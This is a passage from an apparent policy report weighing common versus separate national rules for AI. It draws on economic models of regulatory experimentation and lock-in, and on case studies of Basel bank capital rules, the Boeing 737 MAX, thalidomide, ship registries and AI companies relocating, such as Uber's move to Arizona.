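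Adding a second independent rule cuts the probability that everyone misses the hazard from 0.2 to 0.04, about four-fifths of the reduction that four rules achieve. Bronk and Jacoby expect the same pattern, based on portfolio theory, where a modest number of unrelated investments gives most of the protection. They conclude that the world needs a moderate number of regimes that fail in different ways, and that small countries do not need their own.

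### How copying erodes independence

Jurisdictions with separate laws can still make the same mistakes. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, notes that ten US states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The eleven states' statutes therefore count as one rule in the table.

Errors can also be correlated when no government copies another's law. Suppose existing methods cannot detect one hazard in twenty, and the four rules miss all other hazards independently, with each rule's overall miss rate still 0.2. The probability that all four miss a hazard is then about 0.05, more than 30 times the figure for full independence. AI regulators may be in this position if they rely on the same few tests, whose reliability is in doubt. Four governments could write very different laws about who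 runs a test and who sees the result, and still miss the same danger because the test they share cannot detect it.

Copying is also supposed to make diversity useful, since other jurisdictions benefit from an experiment only if they can adopt what worked. This benefit conflicts with the protection that independent rules provide. Jurisdictions that copy a rule before they know how it performed lose that protection and learn nothing in return. If they wait for results, they learn more, but some of them will live with the worse rule until then.

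### Why jurisdictions experiment too little

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Economists have since questioned whether states have enough reason to do so. Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) studied politicians who want to stay in office. Such politicians may lose votes if a new policy fails, and can often copy a policy that has succeeded in a neighbouring state with much less risk.

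In Strumpf's model, two regions choose in each of two periods between a familiar policy and an experimental one of unknown value. Each region also learns from the other's trials, so each is tempted to let the other go first. A central government considers what both regions would learn from a trial, but it has to use the same policy in both. Strumpf found that a central government experiments more than separate regions do if the regions are alike or numerous. If there are several new policies to try, separate regions may experiment more, because each learns more by trying something different from its neighbour.

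Other models reach different conclusions because they give politicians other motives. In *Laboratories of Democracy*, local politicians who care about their reputations can try more varied policies than national politicians, but decentralization produces more learning only if the districts are similar enough. Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007) finds too little experimentation under decentralization and usually too much under a central government. None of these results shows that separate jurisdictions will run the right number of experiments if left alone.

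*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. A new policy costs 0.25 to develop, succeeds with probability one third and is worth 1 to any jurisdiction that uses it. A jurisdiction on its own should try it, because the expected benefit of 0.33 is more than the cost of 0.25.

If an identical neighbour is already experimenting, the first jurisdiction gains from its own attempt only if that attempt succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22. That is less than the cost, so the jurisdiction waits. But a success would have helped the neighbour as well, for a total expected gain of 0.44. This exceeds the cost, so the two together would be better off if both experimented.

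A government that experiments with AI regulation might have to hire engineers to run a new kind of test, or might lose a product launch to a neighbour. Every government that later used the test would benefit. A large jurisdiction has more reason to experiment than a small one, since more of the benefit falls on its own residents.

### Experimenting first and harmonizing later

The choice of which policies to try can also make matters worse. The published version of the paper, Callander and Harstad (2015), finds that jurisdictions left to themselves choose policies that are less useful to their neighbours, to discourage the neighbours from waiting and copying.

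In the model, the possible rules lie on a line, running for example from self-testing by companies to testing by outside experts. A jurisdiction's loss from adopting a rule is the square of the distance between that rule and the one it wants. If two jurisdictions want rules 0.3 apart, and costs and chances of success are as before, the 2013 formulas place their experiments 0.83 apart. Each jurisdiction picks a more extreme rule than it wants so that its neighbour will find the rule too far from its own preference to copy and will have to run its own experiment.

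Callander and Harstad add a central government that imposes one of the two rules on both jurisdictions after seeing the results. If only one rule has succeeded, the government chooses that one. If both have succeeded or both have failed, it chooses the one closer to what the median voter wants. Callander calls this a "clumsy central government" because it can do little except make the policies uniform (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015).

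This uniformity is wasteful at the last stage, because if both experiments succeed, each jurisdiction would prefer its own rule. But the prospect of harmonization changes the experiments they choose earlier, because each wants to avoid living under the other's rule. In the example, the two experiments end up 0.56 apart instead of 0.83, and each jurisdiction's expected payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

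The result holds only under limited conditions. With these numbers, later harmonization stops being worthwhile once the jurisdictions want rules more than about 0.35 apart. With n jurisdictions, it can help only if each experiment's chance of success is below 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two jurisdictions and 25 per cent for four. Callander and Harstad also show that if jurisdictions can charge each other the right price for using a successful policy, leaving them separate is better than harmonizing later.

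Three of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The first is that a failed experiment harms only the jurisdiction that ran it, as Brandeis supposed, but a failed experiment with a downloadable AI model could harm everyone. The second is that governments can see which policy succeeded, but a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may look successful whether or not it works. The third is that somebody has the power to harmonize policy at the end. The US Congress and the EU have that power within their territories, but nobody has it worldwide. The approach therefore suits frequent, local harms within a federation, such as errors by recruitment tools, much better than catastrophic risks worldwide.

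Callander and Harstad suspect that once a central government takes over an issue, experimentation nearly stops. They suggest the government may hand the issue back when it runs out of ideas, as the United States did with welfare policy in the 1990s. For AI, harmonizing after one round of experiments could leave governments with a rule written for models no longer in use.

### How a common rule becomes hard to change

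A mistaken rule does less damage if governments can replace it quickly. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is the classic account of why they might be unable to. In Arthur's model, people take turns choosing between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. An early lead, sometimes due to chance, can become permanent even if another technology would have served everyone better.

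The same can happen with test standards. Suppose that jurisdictions choose in turn between standards M and N. M is worth 10 to its first adopter, and each earlier adopter adds 1, because laboratories and software for it already exist. N is worth 6 to its first adopter, but each earlier adopter adds 3. The first jurisdiction chooses M. The second also chooses M, because it would get 11 from M and only 6 from N, and every later jurisdiction does the same. The fifth gets 14 from M, but it would have got 18 from N if the first four had chosen N.

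Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether an industry could stay stuck with an old standard when a better one was available. They found that companies will switch if they all want to and each knows that the others do too. If they are unsure of each other's wishes, they may keep the old standard even when all of them would gain by switching.

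A simplified version with two governments shows why. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the old AI test and 5 if both adopt a new one. A government that moves alone gets 1, because the other no longer accepts its results. If government A believes that government B will follow with probability f, A expects 5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f from moving first. This is more than the 3 it gets under the old test only if f is above one half. If each government thinks the other is less than 50% likely to follow, neither moves, although both would prefer the new test.

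Governments can solve this by telling each other that they want to change. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make things worse when companies disagree about changing, because without discussion a keen company might have moved first and drawn a reluctant one along. AI regulators are likely to disagree if one country's testing industry is built around the old method.

A formal agreement adds the problem of getting consent. If a treaty needs every member's approval to change, and each member approves independently with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them approve is 0.66 with four members and 0.04 with thirty.

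Slow correction can cancel a common rule's advantage against weakest-link risks. In the four-jurisdiction example, at least one jurisdiction is exposed with probability 0.2 under the common rule and 0.59 under independent rules. Suppose separate jurisdictions take one year to correct an error and changing the common rule takes five. The expected time during which at least one jurisdiction is exposed is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year under the common rule and 0.59 × 1 = 0.59 years under separate rules. The common rule loses its advantage if correcting it takes about three times as long as correcting separate rules. This comparison suits harms that build up over time. It matters less for a dangerous downloadable model, because one release can do lasting harm even if the government fixes its rule quickly.

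Separate rules can become entrenched too. A government may keep a poor test because local companies have already paid to comply with it. But it can change the test without other governments' agreement, and its officials can point to a neighbour with a better test.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied these concerns to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of international bodies for trade, the environment and arms control. A central body can avoid duplicated work, make it easier for poorer countries to take part, and have enough standing to influence powerful states. But it may be brittle when circumstances change, and slow to set up and adapt. The first round of global tariff talks, in 1947, took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986 lasted until 1994. Widening the membership can also weaken commitments.

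Fragmented governance lets countries forum shop, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and its allies moved much of the negotiation over intellectual property from a United Nations agency to trade talks, where they had more leverage. Forum shopping can weaken rules, but it can also let work resume when one body is blocked. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that being locked into a badly designed one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to continue in the meantime.

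### When a weak minimum standard reduces safety

Besides missing a hazard, a rule can lower safety. The model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how a minimum safety standard can do this. A generalist company builds a base model with safety level b, at a cost of b². A specialist company then adapts the base model for a use such as medical screening and raises its safety to s, at a cost of (s − b)². The two companies share revenue equal to s, since customers pay more for a safer product.

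Suppose the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the generalist builds the product to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires specialists, and only specialists, to reach 0.49, just below the 0.50 they already reach. The generalist knows that the specialist must get to 0.49 even if the base model has no safety work in it, so the generalist spends nothing and keeps 0.245. The specialist also receives 0.245, but spends 0.2401 reaching the minimum and keeps almost nothing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In the paper, the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue, and safety again ends at 0.49.

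That loss is small, but it can be larger. With an equal split, the model's formulas give the same result for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50, so a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38. The paper proves that some weak minimum on specialists backfires whenever the two companies share revenue and costs rise in this way. The effect appeared again in simulations of nearly 50,000 games that also included the product's performance, mostly where the minimum was just below the level companies would have reached without one.

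Rules for both companies work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety rises to 1 and each company keeps 0.25, more than it had without regulation. The companies could have agreed on these levels themselves, but without a rule the specialist's promise would not have been credible, because the specialist would have done better by stopping short once the generalist had invested.

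The model has only one regulator. To see what it implies for harmonization, suppose that the generalist sells one base model in four equal markets, each with its own specialist and with revenue and specialists' costs in proportion to its size. The same formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Safety in the market that regulates | Safety in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| No market has a rule | – | 0.50 |
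| One market requires 0.49 of specialists | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All four markets require 0.49 of specialists | 0.49 | – |
| One market requires 0.4 of the generalist | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One market requires 0.5 of the generalist | The generalist leaves | 0.44 |

A weak rule for specialists does harm whether one market adopts it or all do. If only one does, the generalist puts less safety work into the model it sells everywhere, which also harms the markets without the rule. If all four adopted it, the other three would rise from 0.44 to 0.49, still below their level with no rule.

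A rule for the generalist can protect other markets in the same way. One market that requires 0.4 raises safety to 0.65 everywhere, much as in the Brussels effect. But if it requires 0.5, the generalist earns more by leaving that market, and the remaining markets get a less safe model than they had before. A common rule would prevent this because the generalist would have no unregulated market to retreat to.

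The mechanism works only if companies already do safety work voluntarily because customers pay for it. A weak rule then gives them a reason to stop. Customers would plausibly pay for safety in a medical tool that has to be reliable, but they are less likely to pay a developer to prevent a stranger from using its model to make a weapon. A weak rule against that danger would displace less voluntary work, although it might still protect nobody.

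## Evidence from banking, aviation, medicines and shipping

Banks, aircraft, medicines and ships all cross borders, and governments have long regulated them through a mix of shared and national rules. Each industry has had well-documented disasters, which can be studied to see whether uniform or differing rules caused the damage. The answer varies by case, and in banking it is still disputed.

### Why banks got common rules

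A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Holding capital is expensive for the owners, so a country that requires more of it than its neighbours do puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

That fear led to the first global bank rules. According to *Faulty Basel* (Levinson 2010), the US Congress demanded in 1983 that banks hold more capital, after Mexico's default had cost American banks heavily. The bankers objected that Japanese regulators let their banks hold so little capital that those banks could lend cheaply. Congress compromised by telling the Reagan administration to seek a common standard through a committee of central bankers and supervisors that met in Basel, Switzerland.

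Talks stalled because no country wanted to burden its own banks. In 1986 Britain and the United States made their own deal. Japan joined them because it feared that a British and American plan would hurt its banks. The other members then gave in, although the final standards were weaker than those Britain and the United States had accepted.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as the Basel Accord, was meant to make the banking system sounder and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality" between banks. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets, though countries could demand more.

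This history supports the argument for harmonization. The United States wanted a stricter rule but hesitated to adopt it alone, as the two-jurisdiction game predicts when enough business is at stake. Levinson, a critic of the accord, acknowledges that banks everywhere now hold more capital than they did in the 1970s.

### How the risk weights favoured mortgages

The adjustment for risk caused the trouble. The committee gave each type of asset a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. A bank multiplied the asset's value by its weight and held 8 per cent of the result as capital. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, works through the effect on $1,000 of different assets:

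| Asset worth $1,000 | Weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Investment-grade security backed by mortgages | 20% | $16 |
| US government bond | 0% | $0 |

The securities in the third row came from securitization, in which a firm pools many mortgages and sells claims on the repayments. The $40 of capital that supported a $1,000 mortgage could support $2,500 of these securities.

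The accord gave mortgages a low weight because they had "a very low record of loss in most countries". Romano accepts that this was plausible in the 1980s, when lenders gave mortgages to people with good credit, but adds that some governments also wanted to encourage home ownership. By the mid-2000s, lenders were making many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. These borrowers could often repay only by taking out a new loan after the house rose in value.

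Rating agencies still gave top grades to the safest claims on pools of subprime mortgages, because those claims were first in line for repayment. These securities paid more interest than those backed by ordinary mortgages but required banks to hold no more capital, so the capital rule rewarded banks for choosing the riskier securities.

Banks could save even more capital by using a conduit, a separate company that bought loans and securities with money borrowed from investors, often for less than a month at a time. The debt it sold was called asset-backed commercial paper, and the bank promised to repay investors if the conduit could not. The 1988 accord gave a zero weight to most bank commitments of up to a year, and regulators in most countries required no capital against guarantees worded as short-term support. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013)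 found that avoiding capital requirements was an important motive for setting up conduits, and that banks with less capital structured their guarantees this way more often.

*Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes a conduit called Ormond Quay, run by Sachsen Landesbank, a regional German bank. In July 2007 it held $11.4 billion of securities, more than half of them backed by home mortgages, and had only about $36 million of its own capital. Sachsen and another German bank, IKB, had given guarantees worth more than three times their own equity. They were the first banks in the crisis to need a government rescue.

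### The argument that harmonization spread the crisis

Romano argues that the Basel rules turned what might have been a mostly American banking crisis into a global one. The rules gave banks in many countries the same reason to buy the same assets, so they all suffered when those assets lost value. Many banks also used similar risk models, which led them to sell at the same time and push prices down further. Bronk and Jacoby warn about this kind of correlated error in their theoretical work.

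Her main figures are for conduits in January 2007, when commercial banks had sponsored $714 billion of commercial paper sold in dollars. Banks based outside the United States accounted for $412 billion of it, or 58 per cent. These totals come from Acharya and Schnabl's data, in which German banks had sponsored $139 billion, British banks $93 billion, Dutch banks $57 billion and French banks $51 billion.

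The $412 billion figure measures what foreign banks might have to cover in dollars if investors stopped lending to their conduits. It is not the amount those banks had invested in American mortgages, because conduits also held car loans, credit card debt and unpaid business invoices, and some of the assets were European.

In August 2007 many investors stopped lending to conduits. After the French bank BNP Paribas announced on 9 August that it could not value some of its funds, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight loans rose within a day from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Acharya and Schnabl found that the shares of banks with large conduits relative to their equity fell further that month. This supports the claim that the exposure was global from the start.

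The accord was also hard to correct. Work on its replacement, Basel II, began in 1998, but the committee didn't approve it until 2004. Romano suggests regulators may have been slower to question the mortgage weights because they knew any change needed agreement among many countries. After the crisis, the committee raised capital requirements but kept the preference for mortgages.

National bargaining affected the rules too. The definition of capital included deferred tax assets, which mattered to Japanese banks, and rights to collect mortgage payments, which mattered to American ones. Romano sees little other justification for counting either as capital.

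Countries that adopt a common rule can also adopt its omissions. Some banks that seemed to have enough capital ran out of cash in the crisis. Levinson notes that hardly any country had strong rules on cash reserves, because Basel II didn't require them.

### How much of the blame belongs to the common rule

Much of the dangerous lending took place outside the Basel rules. In June 2007 the "shadow banking" sector, which borrows and lends like a bank without being regulated as one, had gross liabilities of about $22 trillion, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were not commercial banks, and specialised companies regulated by US states made many of the mortgages.

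Romano concedes all of this but replies that banks, on average, held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, and that the large non-US institutions that failed were banks under Basel rules. She infers that investors without the Basel incentive did not find the securities worth buying in such quantities. But conduits and shadow banks also show that differences in regulation can do damage. The common rule made it expensive for banks to hold loans on their balance sheets, and lighter treatment elsewhere let them avoid it.

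The table also simplifies the history of the 20 per cent weight. American banks got it from a national rule of November 2001. *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017) found that large US banks active in securitization increased their holdings of highly rated securities after that rule. Basel II contained a similar provision, but German and British banks adopted Basel II only in 2006 and 2007, too late to explain most of their exposure in January 2007. The older accord's treatment of short-term guarantees better explains the conduits.

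National regulators also applied the rules differently. In the early 2000s Spain's regulator was worried about a housing boom, and required banks to hold the full 8 per cent in capital against assets in conduits. Acharya and Schnabl found that Santander was the only Spanish bank sponsoring a conduit, and it did so through a British subsidiary. Portugal seems to have had a similar rule, and its banks had no conduits. Both countries could do this without leaving Basel. Many Spanish savings banks still needed rescuing later because of property loans at home.

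Canada's different rule worked badly. In 2004 its regulator began requiring banks to hold capital against standard guarantees, but exempted guarantees that paid out only in a general market disruption. Most Canadian conduits switched to the exempt kind. Two international rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, thought these guarantees too weak and stopped rating Canadian conduits, but a local agency continued. When investors withdrew in 2007, some banks argued that the disruption was not general enough and refused to pay. The conduits they had guaranteed defaulted, and Canadian money market funds were among the investors that lost money.

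Banks under the same rule also held very different amounts of these securities. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) estimated how much each US bank owned. The median bank had less than 0.2 per cent of its assets in them, while Citigroup had 10.7 per cent, or about $201 billion. If the capital rule alone had driven purchases, the banks' holdings would have been more similar. Banks that did more securitization themselves held more, although they may also have gained most from saving capital.

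In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. They found no systematic evidence that stronger regulation helped, although banks did better in countries that placed more restrictions on them. Their measures of regulation covered regulators' formal powers, not how regulators used them. The study also compared strict and lax countries, so it can't show what would have happened if countries had never agreed on common rules.

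Banks have reasons to resemble each other. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, point out that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and that managers rarely lose their jobs for losses their competitors share. Regulators make banks even more alike when they encourage them all to adopt the same "best practice". Goodhart and Wagner propose requiring more capital from banks whose profits or share prices move closely with the rest of the industry. All countries could adopt that rule, so harmonized regulation doesn't have to produce identical banks.

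Romano similarly concedes that a simple leverage ratio, which sets capital as a fixed share of all assets, would not have steered banks towards mortgages even if every country had used it. The accord's 8 per cent minimum should therefore be judged separately from its ranking of assets. The minimum addressed a real fear that countries would weaken their capital rules to help their banks compete, while the ranking and the exemption for guarantees gave banks in many countries the same reason to take the same risk.

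The evidence does not show that different national rules would have prevented the crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed excessive borrowing, poor corporate governance and ill-prepared officials. US regulators could have raised the requirements for mortgage securities on their own, but both main parties wanted more people to own homes.

Advocates of diversity accept that it has drawbacks. Dieter and Higgott (2011), in *Eggs in the wrong basket?*, praise Switzerland for demanding extra capital from its two largest banks, but expect some firms to move to places with lighter rules. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes letting countries depart from Basel only after review by their peers.

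### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country carries out most of the approval work for a new aircraft design. Regulators elsewhere usually check selected points and accept the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the home regulator for the Boeing 737 MAX, approved the aircraft in March 2017 after delegating much of the detailed work to Boeing employees.

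The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked, and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete system. Regulators in other countries had therefore repeated the FAA's mistake when they accepted an approval based on an incomplete understanding of the aircraft. The harm came from uniformity, which arose more because regulators recognised the FAA's judgement than because their laws were identical.

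After the second crash, the regulators diverged. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed the next day, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada and the United States grounded it on 13 March.

Regulators also differed over the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the EU's regulator in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The EU's regulator carried out its own review of the flight controls and, unlike the FAA, allowed pilots to disconnect a false stall warning that could distract them.

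Regulators' independent power to ground the MAX helped less after the first crash, in October 2018. Every regulator could have grounded the plane then, but none did for more than four months. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It did not publish the estimate, so foreign regulators could not act on it.

Separate certification in every country might not have found the fault either. Most regulators would have relied on the same Boeing documents, and many have far fewer engineers than the FAA. Commercial flying has also become very safe under shared approvals. A second well-staffed regulator with full access to the design could have helped, but dozens of separate approvals would probably have mostly added work.

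### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, when West German law did not require proof of safety before sale. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and companies sold it in more than 40 countries. The drug damaged embryos early in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies were born with missing limbs or other severe injuries.

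A 1938 US law required companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, sales could begin. In September 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. British reports of nerve damage in patients added to her doubts, and she asked what the drug might do to a fetus.

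In March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the country, some of them after Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

Regulatory differences between countries limited the harm from thalidomide. If the United States had been obliged to accept a drug already on sale in West Germany, many more American children would have suffered. But Canada had a broadly similar law that also required companies to submit safety evidence, and it allowed the drug onto the market in April 1961 while the United States did not. The judgement of a separate reviewer therefore mattered as much as the wording of the law.

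The American refusal did little to protect people elsewhere at the time, because Kelsey's objections did not stop sales in other countries. Sales in West Germany ended in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to birth defects. Canada left the drug on the market until March 1962. One regulator's caution can provide best-shot protection only if others learn the reasons for it and act on them.

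The longer-term effect on law was greater. In October 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object. Britain set up a committee on drug safety in 1963, and in 1965 the European Economic Community required its members to authorise medicines before sale. The European governments acted mainly because of the injured children, but the US system gave them an example of review before sale.

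A common minimum standard requiring safety testing in 1957 might have prevented much of the harm, though Canada shows that such a rule can fail. Stricter review also delayed some useful heart drugs, which reached American patients years later than British ones in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Ships and their flags

International law gives a ship the nationality of the country that registers it. That country, the flag state, has the main responsibility for enforcing safety rules on board. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships from owners anywhere, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". In 1922 American owners moved two passenger liners to Panama's register, partly so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948 and had the world's largest fleet by the late 1960s.

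Registering a ship under a flag of convenience is a pure case of regulatory arbitrage, because the owner moves only the paperwork. The flag state earns fees, and the owner can save on taxes, wages and sometimes maintenance. Crews and foreign coasts bear most of the risk. In March 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil.

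Treaties already set common safety standards for ships, and many open registries had joined those treaties. The harmful differences were mostly in enforcement, as in the earlier example of two AI regulators with the same rule but different staff. One wreck also doesn't prove that a stricter flag state would have found the fault.

The *Amoco Cadiz* spill led European governments to act in their own ports. In January 1982, 14 maritime authorities signed an agreement in Paris, each aiming to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it. They apply international treaty standards even to ships whose flag state has not signed the treaty, so an owner cannot avoid the standards in these ports by registering a ship in such a state.

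The authorities also share their findings and publish a ranking of flags by detention record. Ships with poorly ranked flags face more inspections, so their owners lose time, which gives registries a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both open registries, have since joined the Paris group's list of the best-performing flags. Other regions have set up similar systems.

Port inspection is a form of the market-access rule in the two-jurisdiction game. It works because ships have to unload somewhere, but it has closed only part of the gap. Inspectors let the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sail before they broke up off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, because a short visit reveals little about corrosion inside a tank. Since 2022, old tankers carrying Russian oil have avoided strict ports and sailed past European coasts, some under false flags.

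Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 2 a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by shipowners. Double hulls, better navigation and stricter liability also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to port inspection.

### Applying the cases to AI

Regulators could inspect AI models that companies run on their own servers, much as port inspectors check foreign ships. Models that anyone can download can enter a country without such an inspection, so the shipping case supports common minimum standards in the countries where developers release them.

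The Basel weights suggest a danger in how AI laws define frontier models. If every country exempted models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, developers everywhere would have a reason to stay just below the limit, just as banks moved towards assets with low weights. If smaller models later became dangerous, every country would have the same gap in its rules. A shared threshold would be safer if each country could lower it on its own, as Spain's regulator could raise its capital charge.

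Some proposals would have governments accept each other's tests of AI models. The 737 MAX case shows that a government doing this would still need the underlying data and staff who can question it. The thalidomide case also supports a second independent review, and shows why a regulator that refuses a product should publish its reasons.

These industries differ in how quickly harm becomes visible. The two MAX crashes came less than five months apart, and regulators responded to the second within days. Thalidomide was on sale for four years before doctors identified the cause of the injuries. The mistake about mortgages stayed hidden even longer. Romano notes that subprime loans performed as expected from 1998 to 2006, because house prices kept rising and borrowers could refinance.

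Regulators can learn from each other's experience when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause. Some AI harms are like that, such as dangerous advice from a medical chatbot. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the mortgages, because years without an incident may show only that nobody has tried.

The choice of cases also limits the conclusions they can support. People remember the 737 MAX because a shared approval failed, and pay little attention to the many designs that one competent regulator checked well for everyone else. Likewise, Kelsey's refusal is famous because she was right, while the patients who died waiting for a good drug are hard to identify. A fair test would count the mistakes under shared and separate review in a large sample of approvals, and none of these cases comes from such a sample. Including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under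 which countries jointly phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would make harmonization look much better.

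## Evidence on where AI companies develop, test and launch

A shipowner can escape a strict flag state by changing the ship's paperwork. An AI company has more ways to avoid a rule, and some are much more expensive than others. It can move its headquarters or staff, train or test its models elsewhere, withhold a product from a strict market, or serve that market from outside. A threat to do any of these is weaker evidence than the act itself, because threats are easy to make and may work without being carried out.

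### Moving headquarters or staff

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. That June, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter warning that the law could push innovative firms abroad. Because legislators could still change the text, both warnings are better evidence of what companies wanted from the law than of whether they would leave. The warnings could still affect policy if legislators believed them.

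Surveys have a similar weakness. In late 2022 the German organisation appliedAI asked 113 AI start-ups in the EU about the draft Act, and 16 per cent said they were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Saying so didn't commit them to anything, and the respondents had an interest in a lighter law. Start-ups also move to be near American investors and customers, and a survey of intentions can't show how many would have left anyway or whether those that left became less careful.

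Investment records are better evidence, though they mostly concern privacy law. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. They reported in a 2018 working paper that weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised fell by 39.6 per cent. The data ended a few months after the law took effect, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. The drop in deals also doesn't show that companies relocated, because some may have stayed in the EU with less money or never started.

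Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Moving abroad would not have helped these developers, because the GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Many discontinued their apps instead, and any market-access rule carries this risk.

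Most of the AI Act has applied only since August 2026, so a before-and-after study of where start-ups locate would have about four months of data from the "after" period. It would also have to separate the law's effect from the effects of American capital, computing capacity and salaries.

### Training models elsewhere

A British copyright case shows how much the location of training can matter. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI for training an image generator on its pictures without permission. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy.

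Stability therefore benefited from training abroad, but the case doesn't show that it trained abroad for that reason. Developers also need chips and electricity, and rent computing capacity where both are available. The EU has tried to remove the advantage of training abroad by requiring anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with its copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

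A safety rule about the finished product can work the same way, but it does less to address dangers that arise during development, such as theft of the model or the company's own use of it before release.

### Uber's move to Arizona

The best-documented completed move involves self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber began a trial in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber planned to use 16 Volvos, each with two people in the front seats, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). California's rule covered cars that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that the rule did not apply to its cars because a person had to monitor them constantly.

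California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars after a week. The next day, Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company and said his state welcomed it "with open arms and wide open roads".

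Cost can hardly explain the move. The permit cost $150, and by March 2017, 26 other companies had one, including Ford and Tesla, according to Fortune (2017). Uber may have objected more to California's requirement that permit holders report crashes and, each year, how often the self-driving system had disengaged.

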